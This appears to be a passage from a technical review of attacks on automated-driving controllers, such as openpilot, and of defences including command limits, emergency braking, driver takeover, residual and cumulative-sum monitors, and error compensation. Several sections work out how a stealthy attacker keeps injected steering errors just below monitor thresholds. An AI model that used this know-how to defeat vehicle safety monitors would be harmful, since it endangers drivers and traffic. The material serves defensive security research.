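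The direction of the injected errors also matters. Wu and colleagues compared their trained attacker with simpler ones that injected random errors, either at random times or only during risky manoeuvres. The trained attacker did significantly better. Some of the simpler attackers also acted at risky moments, so part of the difference must come from pushing consistently towards the other car.

To have any effect, an error must still be too large for feedback to correct in time. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, well-timed errors lost most of their effect when the budget, the limit on their size, fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Once an error is large enough, the traffic situation and the error's duration largely determine whether it causes a collision. A safety test that injects faults at random moments will therefore miss many of the dangerous cases, even if it covers every size.

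### What the simulations leave out

Zhou and colleagues ran openpilot without the panda's firmware checks. This makes little difference to most of their results, because they kept the altered values within the range the panda would accept. In a real car, the panda might have blocked the larger commands in their comparison. They also ran openpilot without automatic emergency braking, which could have prevented some of the collisions with the car ahead. Chen and colleagues later added both protections to simulations of openpilot.

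The simulated openpilot also kept its lane poorly. Even without an attack, it touched or crossed a lane line about once every two seconds. A car already close to the line has less margin than normal, so the measured steering times may be shorter than they would be for a well-centred car. The software has also changed considerably since version 0.8.9.

Wu and colleagues' overtaking scenario leaves unusually little room. They set the modular agent to change lanes only when the car in front is within 2 m, a gap it would cover in 0.2 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Real drivers and any production system would pull out much earlier, and other drivers might also brake or move aside.

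Other simplifications make the simulated agents look better than they would be on a road. The end-to-end agent received images in which the simulator had labelled every object correctly, so its corrections were never based on mislabelled objects. Wu and colleagues also trained and tuned all three agents for this one stretch of motorway, and they note that the agents may drive worse elsewhere. The attacker had a similar advantage, because it practised in the same simulator against the same agent it later attacked. It would probably time its injected errors less well against a real car with different tyres and a slower steering motor.

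Tests on a full-size vehicle could show which of these effects is larger. The Singapore Institute of Technology lists work by Wu and colleagues on these attacks under a project that planned to test its solutions on an autonomous vehicle belonging to DSO, Singapore's defence research organisation. The attack results described here all come from simulation. Nguyen and colleagues altered the policy output of a physical robot, but it drove at no more than 2 m/s. At that speed, a given steering angle produces less than 1% of the sideways acceleration it produces at 25 m/s.

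## How much do command limits, automatic braking and drivers protect?

Zhou and colleagues' simulations had no firmware check or automatic emergency braking. A car on the road may have both, along with a driver who is watching. Command limits slow a deviation, emergency braking can prevent a collision with something ahead, and a driver can steer the car back to its path after a delay.

### What openpilot's firmware restricts

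The panda, openpilot's interface to the car, blocks all commands until the driver turns on cruise control, and again as soon as the driver brakes, comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. After injecting wrong commands in tests, comma.ai added the limits on the commands themselves.

These checks run outside the neural network, so a faulty policy cannot disable them. But the firmware has no information about the road, so it allows a wrong command that is no larger than a correct one could be. The panda also cannot stop an attacker who changes the command after it leaves the panda, on the car's own network.

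Chen and colleagues took the acceleration limits of 2 and −3.5 m/s² from comma.ai's published safety design. In its current *Safety* documentation, comma.ai refers to two international standards, ISO 15622 and ISO 11270, and gives no figures in m/s², so the limits in today's code may differ.

An acceleration limit of 2 m/s² usually gives a driver enough time to react. In the earlier example, the unwanted acceleration took 5.5 s to close a 30 m gap. A driver who starts to brake after 2.5 s has about 24 m left and is closing at only 5 m/s. But if the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² from the start, the same driver has 11 m left and is closing at 15 m/s, which is too late to avoid a collision even with full braking.

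Steering limits depend on what kind of command the car accepts. In cars that accept only steering torque commands, the firmware can cap the torque and how fast it changes. These caps limit sideways motion only roughly, because steering resistance varies. They also help the driver overpower the steering motor.

In cars that accept a steering angle, a single fixed limit would not suit every speed. The example car reaches a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² with its wheels turned 19 degrees at 5 m/s, but only 0.77 degrees at 25 m/s. In 2025, comma.ai redesigned the limits for Tesla cars in *openpilot 0.9.9* so that the maximum sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay the same at every speed. It planned to do the same for other cars that accept a steering angle.

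### How far can the car stray within the limits?

This example uses illustrative limits of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for sideways jerk. The jerk limit is close to the 0.5 g per second (4.9 m/s³) that *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in a catalogue of driving-safety measures, attributes to a UN regulation. comma.ai's estimate of 1 m sideways in 0.9 s implies slightly stronger steering.

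An attacker who steers as hard as these limits allow needs a time t_r = a/j to build up the full acceleration a at jerk j. After that, the offset is

$$y(t) = \frac{j\,t_r^3}{6} + \frac{j\,t_r^2}{2}\,(t-t_r) + \frac{a}{2}\,(t-t_r)^2.$$

The build-up takes 0.6 s. By then the example car is 0.18 m off its path and moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. It reaches the line after 1.06 s. A driver with a reaction time of 2.5 s would not start to correct until the car was 7.3 m off its path, about two lane widths.

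| Acceleration limit | Jerk limit | Time to use up 0.9 m | Offset after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | None | 0.77 s | 9.4 m |
| 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 1.06 s | 7.3 m |
| 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ | 1.29 s | 5.6 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 1.24 s | 4.1 m |
| 0.29 m/s² | None | 2.5 s | 0.9 m |

Halving either limit keeps the car in its lane only about 0.2 s longer. Keeping it there for 2.5 s would require an acceleration limit of 0.29 m/s². The car could then not follow even a gentle motorway bend of 1,000 m radius, which requires 0.63 m/s².

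A jerk limit of 0.35 m/s³ would also give the driver 2.5 s and still allow the car to take the bend. But the controller would need 1.8 s to build up the steering for the bend, and would be just as slow to counter a gust of wind. Either way, the car would still be moving sideways when the driver began to correct it.

### Which states can an attacker reach?

The table gives no maximum offset because the offset keeps growing as long as the attack lasts. Control theorists study this problem using reachable sets, which contain every state a system can reach through some sequence of permitted commands.

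Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, consider linear systems of the form

$$x_{k+1} = Fx_k + Gu_k, \qquad u_{i,k}^2 \le \gamma_i.$$

Here x is the state, u contains the m commands that an attacker may control, and γᵢ is the square of the limit on command i. The matrix F describes how the state changes without commands, and G describes how the commands affect it. The exact reachable set is too hard to compute, so the method encloses it in an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous state, no permitted sequence of commands can lead to one.

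They find the ellipsoid by looking for a measure of the distance from the target state, V = xᵀPx, that satisfies

$$V_{k+1} \le aV_k + (1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{u_{i,k}^2}{\gamma_i}, \qquad 0<a<1.$$

At each step, V keeps only a fraction a of its old value, and the commands can add at most (1 − a)m. A system that starts at its target therefore never exceeds V = m. The same method can also start from a list of dangerous states and find the loosest command limits that exclude them.

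Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues applied this to three simulated vehicles driving 1 m apart at 60 km/h. Each vehicle had an ordinary distance controller and a second controller that received data over a wireless network and could add up to about 1 m/s² of acceleration or braking. When an attacker took over the second controllers, two vehicles collided. Ruling out collisions required limits between 0.17 and 0.22 m/s², four to six times tighter. With those limits, the same attack caused no collision, but the vehicles took longer to reach their intended speed.

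This guarantee assumes that the ordinary distance controllers keep working and always pull the vehicles back towards the right gap. Without that pull, the reachable set can be unbounded, however tight the limits are. It is unbounded for the example car if an attacker fully controls the steering, because neither the heading error nor the offset shrinks by itself. Under any limit above zero, the attacker can turn the car slightly and let the offset keep growing.

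A working tracking controller can keep the deviation small. With the high-gain design from the earlier example, a constant error of 0.5 degrees leaves the car 5 cm off its path. An attacker who switched the same error from side to side at the worst moments would push the car only about 10% further, if the controller responds without delay and is well damped (a damping ratio of 0.7). A limit on the injected error can therefore bound the deviation, but only if the attacker cannot disable the controller's feedback.

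The controller's corrections and the attack may also have to share one command limit. *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (2019) models an attacker who takes a share α of the permitted command range and leaves the controller with 1 − α. With a limit of 3 m/s², the example car's controller can cancel a steady push on a straight road if the attacker's share is at most half. In the 1,000 m bend, turning already uses part of the range, so the controller can cancel a steady outward push only if the attacker's share is at most about 40%. Delays would lower both figures.

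### Testing the protections together

Chen and colleagues tested the protections in combination. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator, where it drove at 50 mph (22 m/s) towards a slower car initially 60 or 230 m ahead. In five of the six scenarios, the car ahead held its speed, sped up, slowed down, stopped suddenly or changed lanes to reveal another car. In the other, a third car cut in.

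They injected an error into the predicted distance, the predicted curvature or both. The distance error was 10 m at first and rose to 38 m once the car ahead was within 20 m. The curvature error was 3%, which they equate with up to 10 degrees of steering. If those degrees are measured at the steering wheel, the front wheels were off by about 0.7 degrees, slightly more than in the half-degree example. Ten runs of each combination gave 360 simulations for each set of protections, or 120 for each type of error.

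The simulated emergency brake divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It brakes at 90% of full force when this time falls below v/3.8, at 95% below v/5.8 and at full force below v/9.8, where v is the car's own speed in m/s. At 50 mph, these thresholds are 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 s.

Without any protection, every run with an injected error ended in an accident. openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an injected error, ten of them in the scenario where the car ahead stopped suddenly.

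| Protection | Accidents prevented, distance error | Accidents prevented, curvature error | Accidents prevented, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, check and braking on corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, check and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Braking on corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
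| Independent braking | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Machine-learning model | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

An emergency brake with its own sensor prevented every accident from distance errors, whereas one that used the corrupted distance prevented only 19%. Suppose the car is 20 m behind another and closing at 9 m/s. The true time to collision is 2.2 s, which requires full braking. If the corrupted distance is 38 m too long, the brake that uses it calculates 6.4 s and does not activate.

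The 100% may be too optimistic for production cars. The simulated brake responds very early because its thresholds depend on the car's own speed, even if the car ahead is moving. At 50 mph behind a car doing 30 mph, it starts braking about 53 m away, although braking at 3.8 m/s² would match the speeds within 11 m. A system that brakes later to avoid false alarms would have less distance to avoid a crash.

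No combination of protections prevented more than 53% of accidents from curvature errors. Emergency braking alone prevented about 40% of them, although it is not meant to keep a car in its lane. Chen and colleagues explain that openpilot was accelerating towards the car ahead, so the brake stopped the car before it left the lane. On an empty road, the brake would not have activated.

The simulated driver prevented 48% of the curvature accidents, which is surprisingly high given a 2.5 s reaction time. The low speed of the car ahead probably helped, because once openpilot had slowed to 30 mph behind it, the same steering error would have taken 1.7 times as long to move the car out of its lane as at 50 mph. The driver also responds whenever the car comes within half a metre of a lane line. openpilot came that close in four of the six scenarios even without an injected error, so in some runs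 the driver may already have been about to correct the steering when the error began.

### Do the protections interfere with each other?

Chen and colleagues never tested the command check alone, so its effect can only be estimated by comparing results for the driver with and without it. With the check, prevention rose from 40% to 45% for distance errors and fell from 48% to 46% for curvature errors. These differences of six and three runs out of 120 could easily be chance. A check on the size of commands would have little effect if most of the wrong commands were within the permitted range.

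When both errors were injected together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with the check and emergency braking prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between emergency braking and the driver. In their simulation, emergency braking has the highest priority, so it overrides the driver even when the car is leaving its lane and needs steering more than braking.

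Such a conflict is plausible, but the published results suggest that the emergency brake did not cause the drop. The driver with the check and no emergency brake prevented only 38% of accidents, and adding the brake improved that result. The drop appeared when the check was added, and the additional accidents were lane departures, which rose from 22.5% to 54.2% of runs. It is unclear from the results why a limit on commands would cause them. The experiment also had no runs with a driver and an emergency brake but no check, which would have shown whether the brake interferes with the driver.

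The 69% is odd because the driver did better against two simultaneous errors than against either one alone. A driver who brakes because of the wrong distance might incidentally prevent a lane departure, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. These results are therefore weak evidence for giving drivers priority over emergency braking.

Under the simulation's rules, the driver keeps the steering angle fixed during emergency braking, so if the steering is already wrong, the car keeps turning while it slows down. Real drivers can brake and steer at the same time, though they may not do both well in a hurry.

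### How quickly must a driver react?

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with the driver as the only protection and varied the reaction time.

| Reaction time | Accidents prevented, distance error | Accidents prevented, curvature error | Accidents prevented, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 55.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
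| 3.0 s | 43.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

For curvature errors, the largest drop is between reaction times of 1.0 and 1.5 s. This fits the estimate that the example car reaches the line after 1.06 s at the illustrative limits. Beyond 1.5 s, the figures fall slowly and unevenly, and some of the variation is probably due to chance. For distance errors, reacting in 1.0 s was no better than reacting in 2.0 s, because the car had more room ahead than beside it.

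Even 3.5 s may be optimistic for a driver who has stopped paying attention. Koopman warns that a normal automated drive can turn into a fatal crash within seconds, while a supervisor who has tuned out can take tens of seconds to understand the situation again. openpilot disengages if its camera finds the driver distracted, according to comma.ai's *What is openpilot?*, but a driver whose eyes are on the road may still need more than a second to react.

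Slippery roads leave less grip for correcting a steering error. Chen and colleagues reduced the road friction in runs with a driver, the command check and emergency braking that used corrupted data. At half the normal friction, roughly that of a road in heavy rain, the prevention rate hardly changed. At a quarter of normal friction, as on ice, it fell from 47% to 18% for curvature errors, but only from 51% to 43% for distance errors.

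### Could a second learned model take over?

The last protection in the comparison was a small neural network that could replace openpilot's commands. Chen and colleagues trained it on driving without injected errors. From the previous 0.2 s of speed, distance, lane-line positions and commands, it predicts what the accelerator and steering commands should be. At each step, the system compares this prediction with openpilot's output and updates a running total:

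$$S_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; S_t + |y_{\text{ML}} - y_{\text{OP}}| - b\bigr).$$

Here y_ML is the network's command, y_OP is openpilot's, and b allows for ordinary differences between the two. When S exceeds a threshold, the network takes control and keeps it until the two commands differ by less than b.

Against distance errors, the network cut collisions with the car ahead from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, so the network prevented only about a third of accidents overall. Chen and colleagues assumed that it had a separate, uncorrupted source of sensor data, so bad data cannot explain the increase in lane departures. They conclude that the network was poor at keeping the car centred and that a better model would need more careful design and training.

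## Can a monitor detect a deviation in time?

Chen and colleagues used a small network as a backup. It took over only when a running total of disagreements between its commands and openpilot's passed a threshold. Monitors that look for altered commands often keep a similar total, but they compare the command with the car's motion. Whether the alarm comes in time depends largely on how much disagreement is normal, because the threshold has to allow for that much.

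### From command to alarm

The monitor takes the steering command as the controller issued it and predicts how fast the car should turn. A gyroscope measures how fast the car actually turns. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the measurement, combines the result with earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the combined value exceeds a threshold.

For the example car, the bicycle model can supply the prediction. Multiplying the measured turning rate ω by L/v gives the steering angle that would have produced it, so the residual at step k can be written in degrees of steering:

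$$r_k = \frac{L}{v}\,\omega_k - \delta_k.$$

At 25 m/s, an injected steering error of 0.5 degrees makes the car turn 4.5 degrees per second faster than commanded, which gives a residual of 0.5 degrees. The tracking controller's corrections don't reduce the residual, because they are part of the command δ. If the controller cancels the injection completely, the car drives straight while δ is half a degree to one side, and the residual is still 0.5 degrees. The monitor can therefore detect an injection that has hardly moved the car off its path.

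Even without an attack, the residual is never exactly zero, because gyroscopes are noisy, most cars understeer, and the steering motor needs about a tenth of a second to respond. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold, which has to be high enough that these effects don't trigger it.

A windowed test averages the squared residuals over N readings instead:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2 > \tau_w.$$

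Wu and colleagues describe a version in which the sum builds up during the window and resets to zero at the end. Engineers usually match the window to the longest basic manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and set the threshold from the largest prediction errors.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window:

$$S_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - b\bigr), \qquad \text{alarm if } S > \tau.$$

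The allowance b must be larger than the average size of an ordinary residual, so that S keeps returning to zero in normal driving. A lasting error larger than b makes S grow until it passes τ.

### How long detection takes

Suppose the example car's ordinary residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the monitor takes ten independent readings a second. Each of these settings then causes about one false alarm per ten hours of driving: a threshold of 0.47 degrees on single readings, a two-second window with a threshold of 0.027 square degrees, or a cumulative sum with b = 0.2 and τ = 0.3 degrees.

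The table compares their typical detection delays with the latest time at which an alarm would still be useful, assuming as before that the response takes 0.5 s and the fallback steers back at 3 m/s².

| Steering error | Single reading | Two-second window | Cumulative sum | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | Minutes | Tens of seconds | Minutes | 1.5 s |
| 0.25° | About 7 s | 0.8–1.5 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
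| 0.5° | 0.1–0.2 s | 0.3–0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.25 s |
| 1° | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | None early enough |

The cumulative sum helps most with the quarter-degree error, which is rarely detectable from a single reading. The windowed test is slower to detect this error, and its delay depends on when in the window the error begins. If the error begins shortly before the window ends, the test discards what it has added up and starts again.

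The alarm for the 1-degree error comes after 0.1 s, which is early enough only if the response takes less than 0.35 s. No test detects the 0.1-degree error in time, so the car depends on its tracking controller to hold it in the lane.

These results are sensitive to the assumed noise. If the standard deviation were 0.2 degrees, the defender would have to double b and τ to keep the same false-alarm rate. The cumulative sum would then take 0.7 s to detect the half-degree error, too late to keep the car in its lane. Ordinary residuals are also not independent in practice, because a gust or a patch of ice can disturb the car for a second or more. The cumulative sum adds up such a disturbance just as it adds up an attack.

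An acceleration monitor has the same problem with hills, since a 5% slope changes the car's acceleration by about 0.5 m/s². If the monitor has no slope data, b must be at least that large, and an attacker can add 0.5 m/s² without raising an alarm. Closing the 30 m gap to the car ahead would then take 11 s, so a tolerance far too loose for steering is acceptable for speed.

### How much deviation stays undetected?

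The delays above apply to an attacker who ignores the monitor. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and its thresholds, and always stays just below the thresholds. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so they measure how far the attacker can push the system per unit of time without raising an alarm.

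Against a test on single readings, the attacker can hold the residual at the threshold indefinitely. Against a cumulative sum, the largest residual that raises no alarm is

$$|r_1| = \tau + b - S_0, \qquad |r_k| = b \quad \text{for } k \ge 2,$$

where S₀ is the total when the attack begins. The attacker uses up the whole threshold in the first step and can afterwards add only b per step.

On the example car, with S₀ = 0, the cumulative sum allows an error of 0.5 degrees for the first tenth of a second and 0.2 degrees after that. Without feedback, the car would be 0.50 m off its path after one second and would reach the line after 1.4 s. With the single-reading test, the attacker can hold 0.47 degrees throughout, which moves the car 0.92 m in the first second. The cumulative sum nearly halves the undetected deviation at the same false-alarm rate, but the car still leaves its lane.

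How far an undetected error moves the car off its path depends largely on the tracking controller. A steady error of 0.2 degrees leaves the car 2 cm off its path with the high-gain controller from the earlier example and 2 m off with the gentle one. Urbina and colleagues likewise found that the control algorithm affects how much damage an undetected attack can do, and that integral action can limit the damage. A defender therefore has to calculate the undetected deviation for the monitor and controller together.

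The same calculation can also give the settings needed to keep the deviation within a chosen limit. For a driver to have 2.5 s before the car reaches the line, an undetected error could be no larger than about 0.07 degrees. But with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, ordinary residuals already have an average size of 0.08 degrees. With b at 0.07, the sum would therefore keep growing in normal driving and cause repeated false alarms. Only a more accurate prediction or a better sensor would allow a lower b.

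Urbina and colleagues recommend plotting the largest undetected deviation against the average time between false alarms, because false-alarm percentages can mislead. At ten readings a second, a rate of only 0.1% per reading produces a false alarm every 100 s on average.

They tested the method on a small water-treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's water-level reading so that the real level rose faster than the reported one. With a single-reading test, undetected attacks could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A cumulative-sum test prevented the overflow with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate may be acceptable in a plant with an operator on duty, but it would be too high for a driverless car that had to stop on a motorway at each alarm.

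The quality of the prediction also mattered. In another part of the plant, an undetected attacker could make the water dangerously acidic in less than three minutes when the monitor used a simple linear model, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed model.

These attacks were on sensors, and Urbina and colleagues consider it harder to attack actuators undetected, because the attacker often cannot predict exactly how the system will respond. A gust of wind could push the residual over the threshold, so an attacker on a real car would have to stay below the limits calculated above. The undetected deviation is therefore closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what an attacker would achieve.

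### Do physics-based monitors work on cars?

In their survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its state follows the laws of physics. One example is the relation between steering angle, speed and turning rate. Monitors differ in where they get such relations and in how many sensors they need to check them.

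*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses control invariants, which describe how a vehicle and its controller should respond together. The researchers applied the method to eleven robotic vehicles, including multi-rotor drones and a ground rover. It detected attacks on sensors, actuator signals and controller parameters with very little extra computing. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) tested a similar architecture, *SAVIOR*, on two open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles.

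These results may not carry over to cars. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested SAVIOR on 562 attack traces based on sensor recordings from real cars, in which false satellite signals gradually shifted the car's estimated position. SAVIOR performed only slightly better than random guessing. Earlier tests on small vehicles had involved deviations of 5 to 10 m, whereas 1 to 2 m is enough to take a car out of its lane. Road driving is also more varied and harder to model.

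That comparison is weaker evidence about altered steering commands, because the attacks in the traces were slow. Even the most aggressive one took 10 s to move the car 2 m, while a steering error of 0.5 degrees would move the example car that far in about 1.4 s. An altered command also directly changes the turning rate, which a gyroscope measures, so the monitor does not have to estimate a position. But none of these studies measured the detection delay for altered steering on a full-size car at motorway speed.

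Wu and colleagues built a detector for altered steering based on the car's kinematics. It switches on the learned path correction only when it detects an attack, so the correction does not disturb normal driving. They warn that most physics-based detectors miss low-magnitude attacks, whether the reference model comes from physical equations or from correlations learned from data.

### Why a corrupted policy raises no alarm

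A better model or a lower threshold does not help a residual monitor detect a wrong command if the command comes from the policy and the car obeys it. *Attack-Resilient Observer Pruning for Path-Tracking Control of Wheeled Mobile Robot* (Zheng and Anubi, 2020) defines such a monitor in a way that explains why. The monitor checks a fixed number of past steps and raises no alarm if any history of motion fits both the commands and the measurements, within noise limits.

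If someone alters the steering command after it leaves the controller, no motion of the car fits both the command and the sensor readings, because the command was to go straight and the car turned. With a corrupted policy, the car's true motion fits both, so a monitor that compares them finds no mismatch. The same would be true of the cars that Sun and colleagues diverted to false destinations.

The definition also reveals a weakness against attackers who alter measurements. Zheng and Anubi show that an attacker who knows the system can choose false measurements that agree with one another and with the model. If more than half of the sensors are corrupted, no method of this type is guaranteed to recover the true state. Zheng and Anubi therefore try to exclude suspect sensors before estimating the motion, an approach they tested on a simulated wheeled robot.

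An altered actuator may also send false reports. In the water plant, a pump kept running after being commanded to switch off, but reported that it was off. The cumulative-sum test still detected the attack because it used the measured acidity of the water. Similarly, a car's steering unit could report the commanded angle while turning the wheels to a different one. A monitor with its own gyroscope would detect this error, but one that relied on the steering unit's report would miss it.

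### Comparing the estimated position with the lane

Shen and colleagues built LD3, a monitor that computes the car's offset from the lane centre in two ways. The first uses the localisation system, which combines satellite positioning, a laser scanner and motion sensors, and then looks up the lane on a detailed map. The second uses lane lines in the camera image. A cumulative-sum test adds up the difference between the two offsets.

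LD3 detected the attack in all 562 attack traces and raised no false alarms on the corresponding normal drives. On average, the car was less than 0.5 m off its path at the alarm. In normal driving, the two values differed by up to 0.6 m, so a test on single readings would have needed a threshold above 0.6 m to avoid false alarms. Shen and colleagues also tested LD3 on a full-size research vehicle at 2 and 4 m/s, where it detected the attack at a deviation of about 0.5 m.

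Shen and colleagues obtained the perfect detection rate using camera data from normal drives. They calculated how far the attack would have moved the car and added that distance to the recorded lane positions. The monitor also needs visible lane lines, although only 0.8% of the successful attacks in an earlier study happened where there were none. Against an idealised attacker who evades detection, LD3 kept the deviation below the distances that define a successful attack, 1.3 m on local roads and 1.9 m on highways, but the example car could still cross the line within those limits because it does so at 0.9 m.

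An alarm at 0.5 m is early enough for a slow drift. If the example car accelerates sideways at 0.04 m/s², which would move it 2 m in 10 s, it reaches the line 1.7 s after the alarm. With a steering error of 0.5 degrees, the car is already moving sideways at 1.4 m/s when the alarm sounds and reaches the line only 0.24 s later.

LD3 would not detect that steering error anyway, because the localisation system and the camera would both correctly show the car leaving its lane, and the difference between them would stay small. LD3 checks the car's estimate of its position, so it complements a residual test on the commands but cannot replace one.

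### Checking the plan and its inputs

A check on the planned trajectory can raise an alarm before the car starts to follow it. If the policy plans 20 times a second, software could reject a bad plan within 0.05 s.

Strict limits on acceleration and turning rate would cause many false alarms with some current policies. In tests by Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, nearly half of VaVAM's planned points exceeded such limits without any attack, so a monitor enforcing them would reject its plans almost constantly. Engineers would have to smooth the plans first or loosen the limits, and looser limits would also let more harmful plans through.

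Limits on what is physically possible cause few false alarms but miss a lot. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies one to the other vehicles that a planner has to avoid. In the attack it studies, false laser-scanner data make another vehicle's heading jump between measurements. The check flags any change in heading larger than the bicycle model allows at the maximum steering angle:

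$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L}.$$

The monitor detected the attack in 178 of 400 scenes (44.5%). For a vehicle like the example car, with a maximum steering angle of 0.6 radians, the formula allows the heading to change by 35 degrees in a tenth of a second at 25 m/s. No real car could turn that fast at motorway speed, so a limit based on tyre grip would be much tighter.

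Rules about behaviour can catch commands that are physically possible but make no sense in traffic. *TRACER* (2026) applies such rules to adaptive cruise control. For example, a larger gap to the vehicle ahead should not make the car brake harder. TRACER learns the normal bounds of these responses from drives without attacks and starts a recovery procedure when the observed driving breaks them. This can reveal a wrong reaction even if the car obeys its commands exactly. But the gap and speed measurements may be corrupted too, and the rules cover only car-following, where there is usually more time to react than in steering.

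*AD$^2$* (2026) presents another monitor, a small transformer network that detects disturbances an attacker could cause in the camera images of end-to-end driving systems by using sound or electromagnetic waves. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the disturbances badly affected driving even when they appeared in only some of the images, and the network detected them effectively. The tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. *AD$^2$* does not establish whether the network can run in real time on a car, so its detection delay cannot yet be compared with the second or so available to respond to a steering error.

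### What a monitor shares with the system it checks

A monitor adds little protection if the same error affects both it and the system it checks, as with the emergency brake that used the corrupted distance. The judgements in the table below are based on each monitor's design, and no experiment has compared them all on the same attacks.

| Monitor | Altered steering command | Wrong output from the policy | Shared parts that could defeat it |
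|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test on steering | Detects it if larger than about b | Misses it | The network that carries the command; the gyroscope |
| LD3 | Misses it | Detects it only if a false position caused it | The camera; the map |
| Plan rules | Miss it | Detect it if the plan breaks a rule | The policy's perception of the road and traffic |
| TRACER | Misses it | May detect a wrong speed response | The distance and speed sensors |
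| AD² | Misses it | Detects it only if the image shows a disturbance | The camera |

A second policy with its own sensors, like the backup network Chen and colleagues tested, is the most general check, because the monitor can compare the two policies' commands for the same scene. But two good policies often make different reasonable choices, such as passing a parked car at different distances. The allowance b must cover those differences, which can easily exceed half a degree of steering at motorway speed.

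Combining monitors covers more kinds of error but adds up their false alarms. Five independent monitors that each raise one false alarm every ten hours would together raise one every two hours. False alarms would be rare if the car reacted only when two monitors agreed. But as the table shows, only the residual test detects an altered steering command, so the car would not react to that error.

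## What should the vehicle do after detection?

After an alarm, the car can correct the steering command, estimate the injected error and subtract it, switch to another controller, or stop. Some alarms will be false, so the harm from a needless response matters. Passengers may not notice a needless correction of a fraction of a degree, but a needless stop on a motorway endangers them and the traffic behind them.

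### Adding a learned correction

Wu and colleagues' path correction system runs the modular agent's feedback controller continuously. When their detector finds signs of an attack, a second network, trained under simulated attacks, adds its own steering correction. The design is meant to combine the precision of feedback control with the learned agent's greater tolerance of large errors.

A 78% reduction in path deviation, the largest reported, would shrink a 4 m deviation to 0.88 m, just under the example car's 0.9 m margin. The reduction depends on the attacker being able to bias the steering command but not replace it, because replacing it would stop the correction from reaching the wheels.

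Before choosing this design, Wu and colleagues retrained the end-to-end agent under attack (adversarial training), and it lost some of its normal driving skill. Adding more attack-free episodes reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

The alternative, a progressive neural network, keeps the original network and adds a second one for use under attack. It performed better under attack than the retrained agent, but it switched between the two networks by comparing the attack budget with a threshold, and that budget would not be available in a real car. Wu and colleagues concluded that the method requires prior knowledge of the attacker's strategy.

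The path correction system shares this weakness to a lesser degree, because its second network was also trained on simulated attacks. But if an unfamiliar attack causes that network to make errors, the feedback controller still steers the vehicle towards the path.

Later work has tried to improve adversarial training. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) train a driving agent against an adversary that learns to cause dangerous events, and constrain how far the attacks can distort the agent's driving. They report a success rate at least 27.9% higher than earlier methods. The constraint addresses the loss of normal driving skill, but the agent still learns only from the kind of adversary it trains against.

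### Estimating the error and subtracting it

A car can also work out the injected error from its own motion, without having practised against any attack. Mousavi, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with an observer, an algorithm that estimates quantities the sensors do not measure directly. They describe the car's motion as

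$$\chi_{k+1} = A\chi_k + B(u_k + \alpha_k),$$

where χ contains the offset, the heading error and their rates of change, u is the steering command and α is the injected error. The matrices A and B describe how the car moves and how it responds to steering.

The observer runs this model alongside the car and treats α as one more unknown, which it assumes stays the same from one step to the next. When the measured motion differs from the prediction, the observer adjusts its estimate, α̂. The controller subtracts the estimate from its normal command, so u = Kχ − α̂, where K contains the feedback gains. The car then moves according to

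$$\chi_{k+1} = (A+BK)\chi_k + B(\alpha_k-\hat\alpha_k).$$

Only the estimation error still disturbs the car. Integral action achieves something similar, but it has to wait for an offset to add up.

The system is event-triggered, meaning it sends new data to the controller only when the car's state has changed enough since the last transmission. In normal driving it sent data about every 0.15 s, during which the example car travels almost 4 m.

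Mousavi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation at 30 m/s, with an injected steering error that swung between 0.15 radians left and right every two seconds. Compensation kept the car within 0.1 m of its path, compared with a deviation of almost 1 m without it. The system detected the attack after 0.14 s, and the observer's estimate took 0.24 s to settle.

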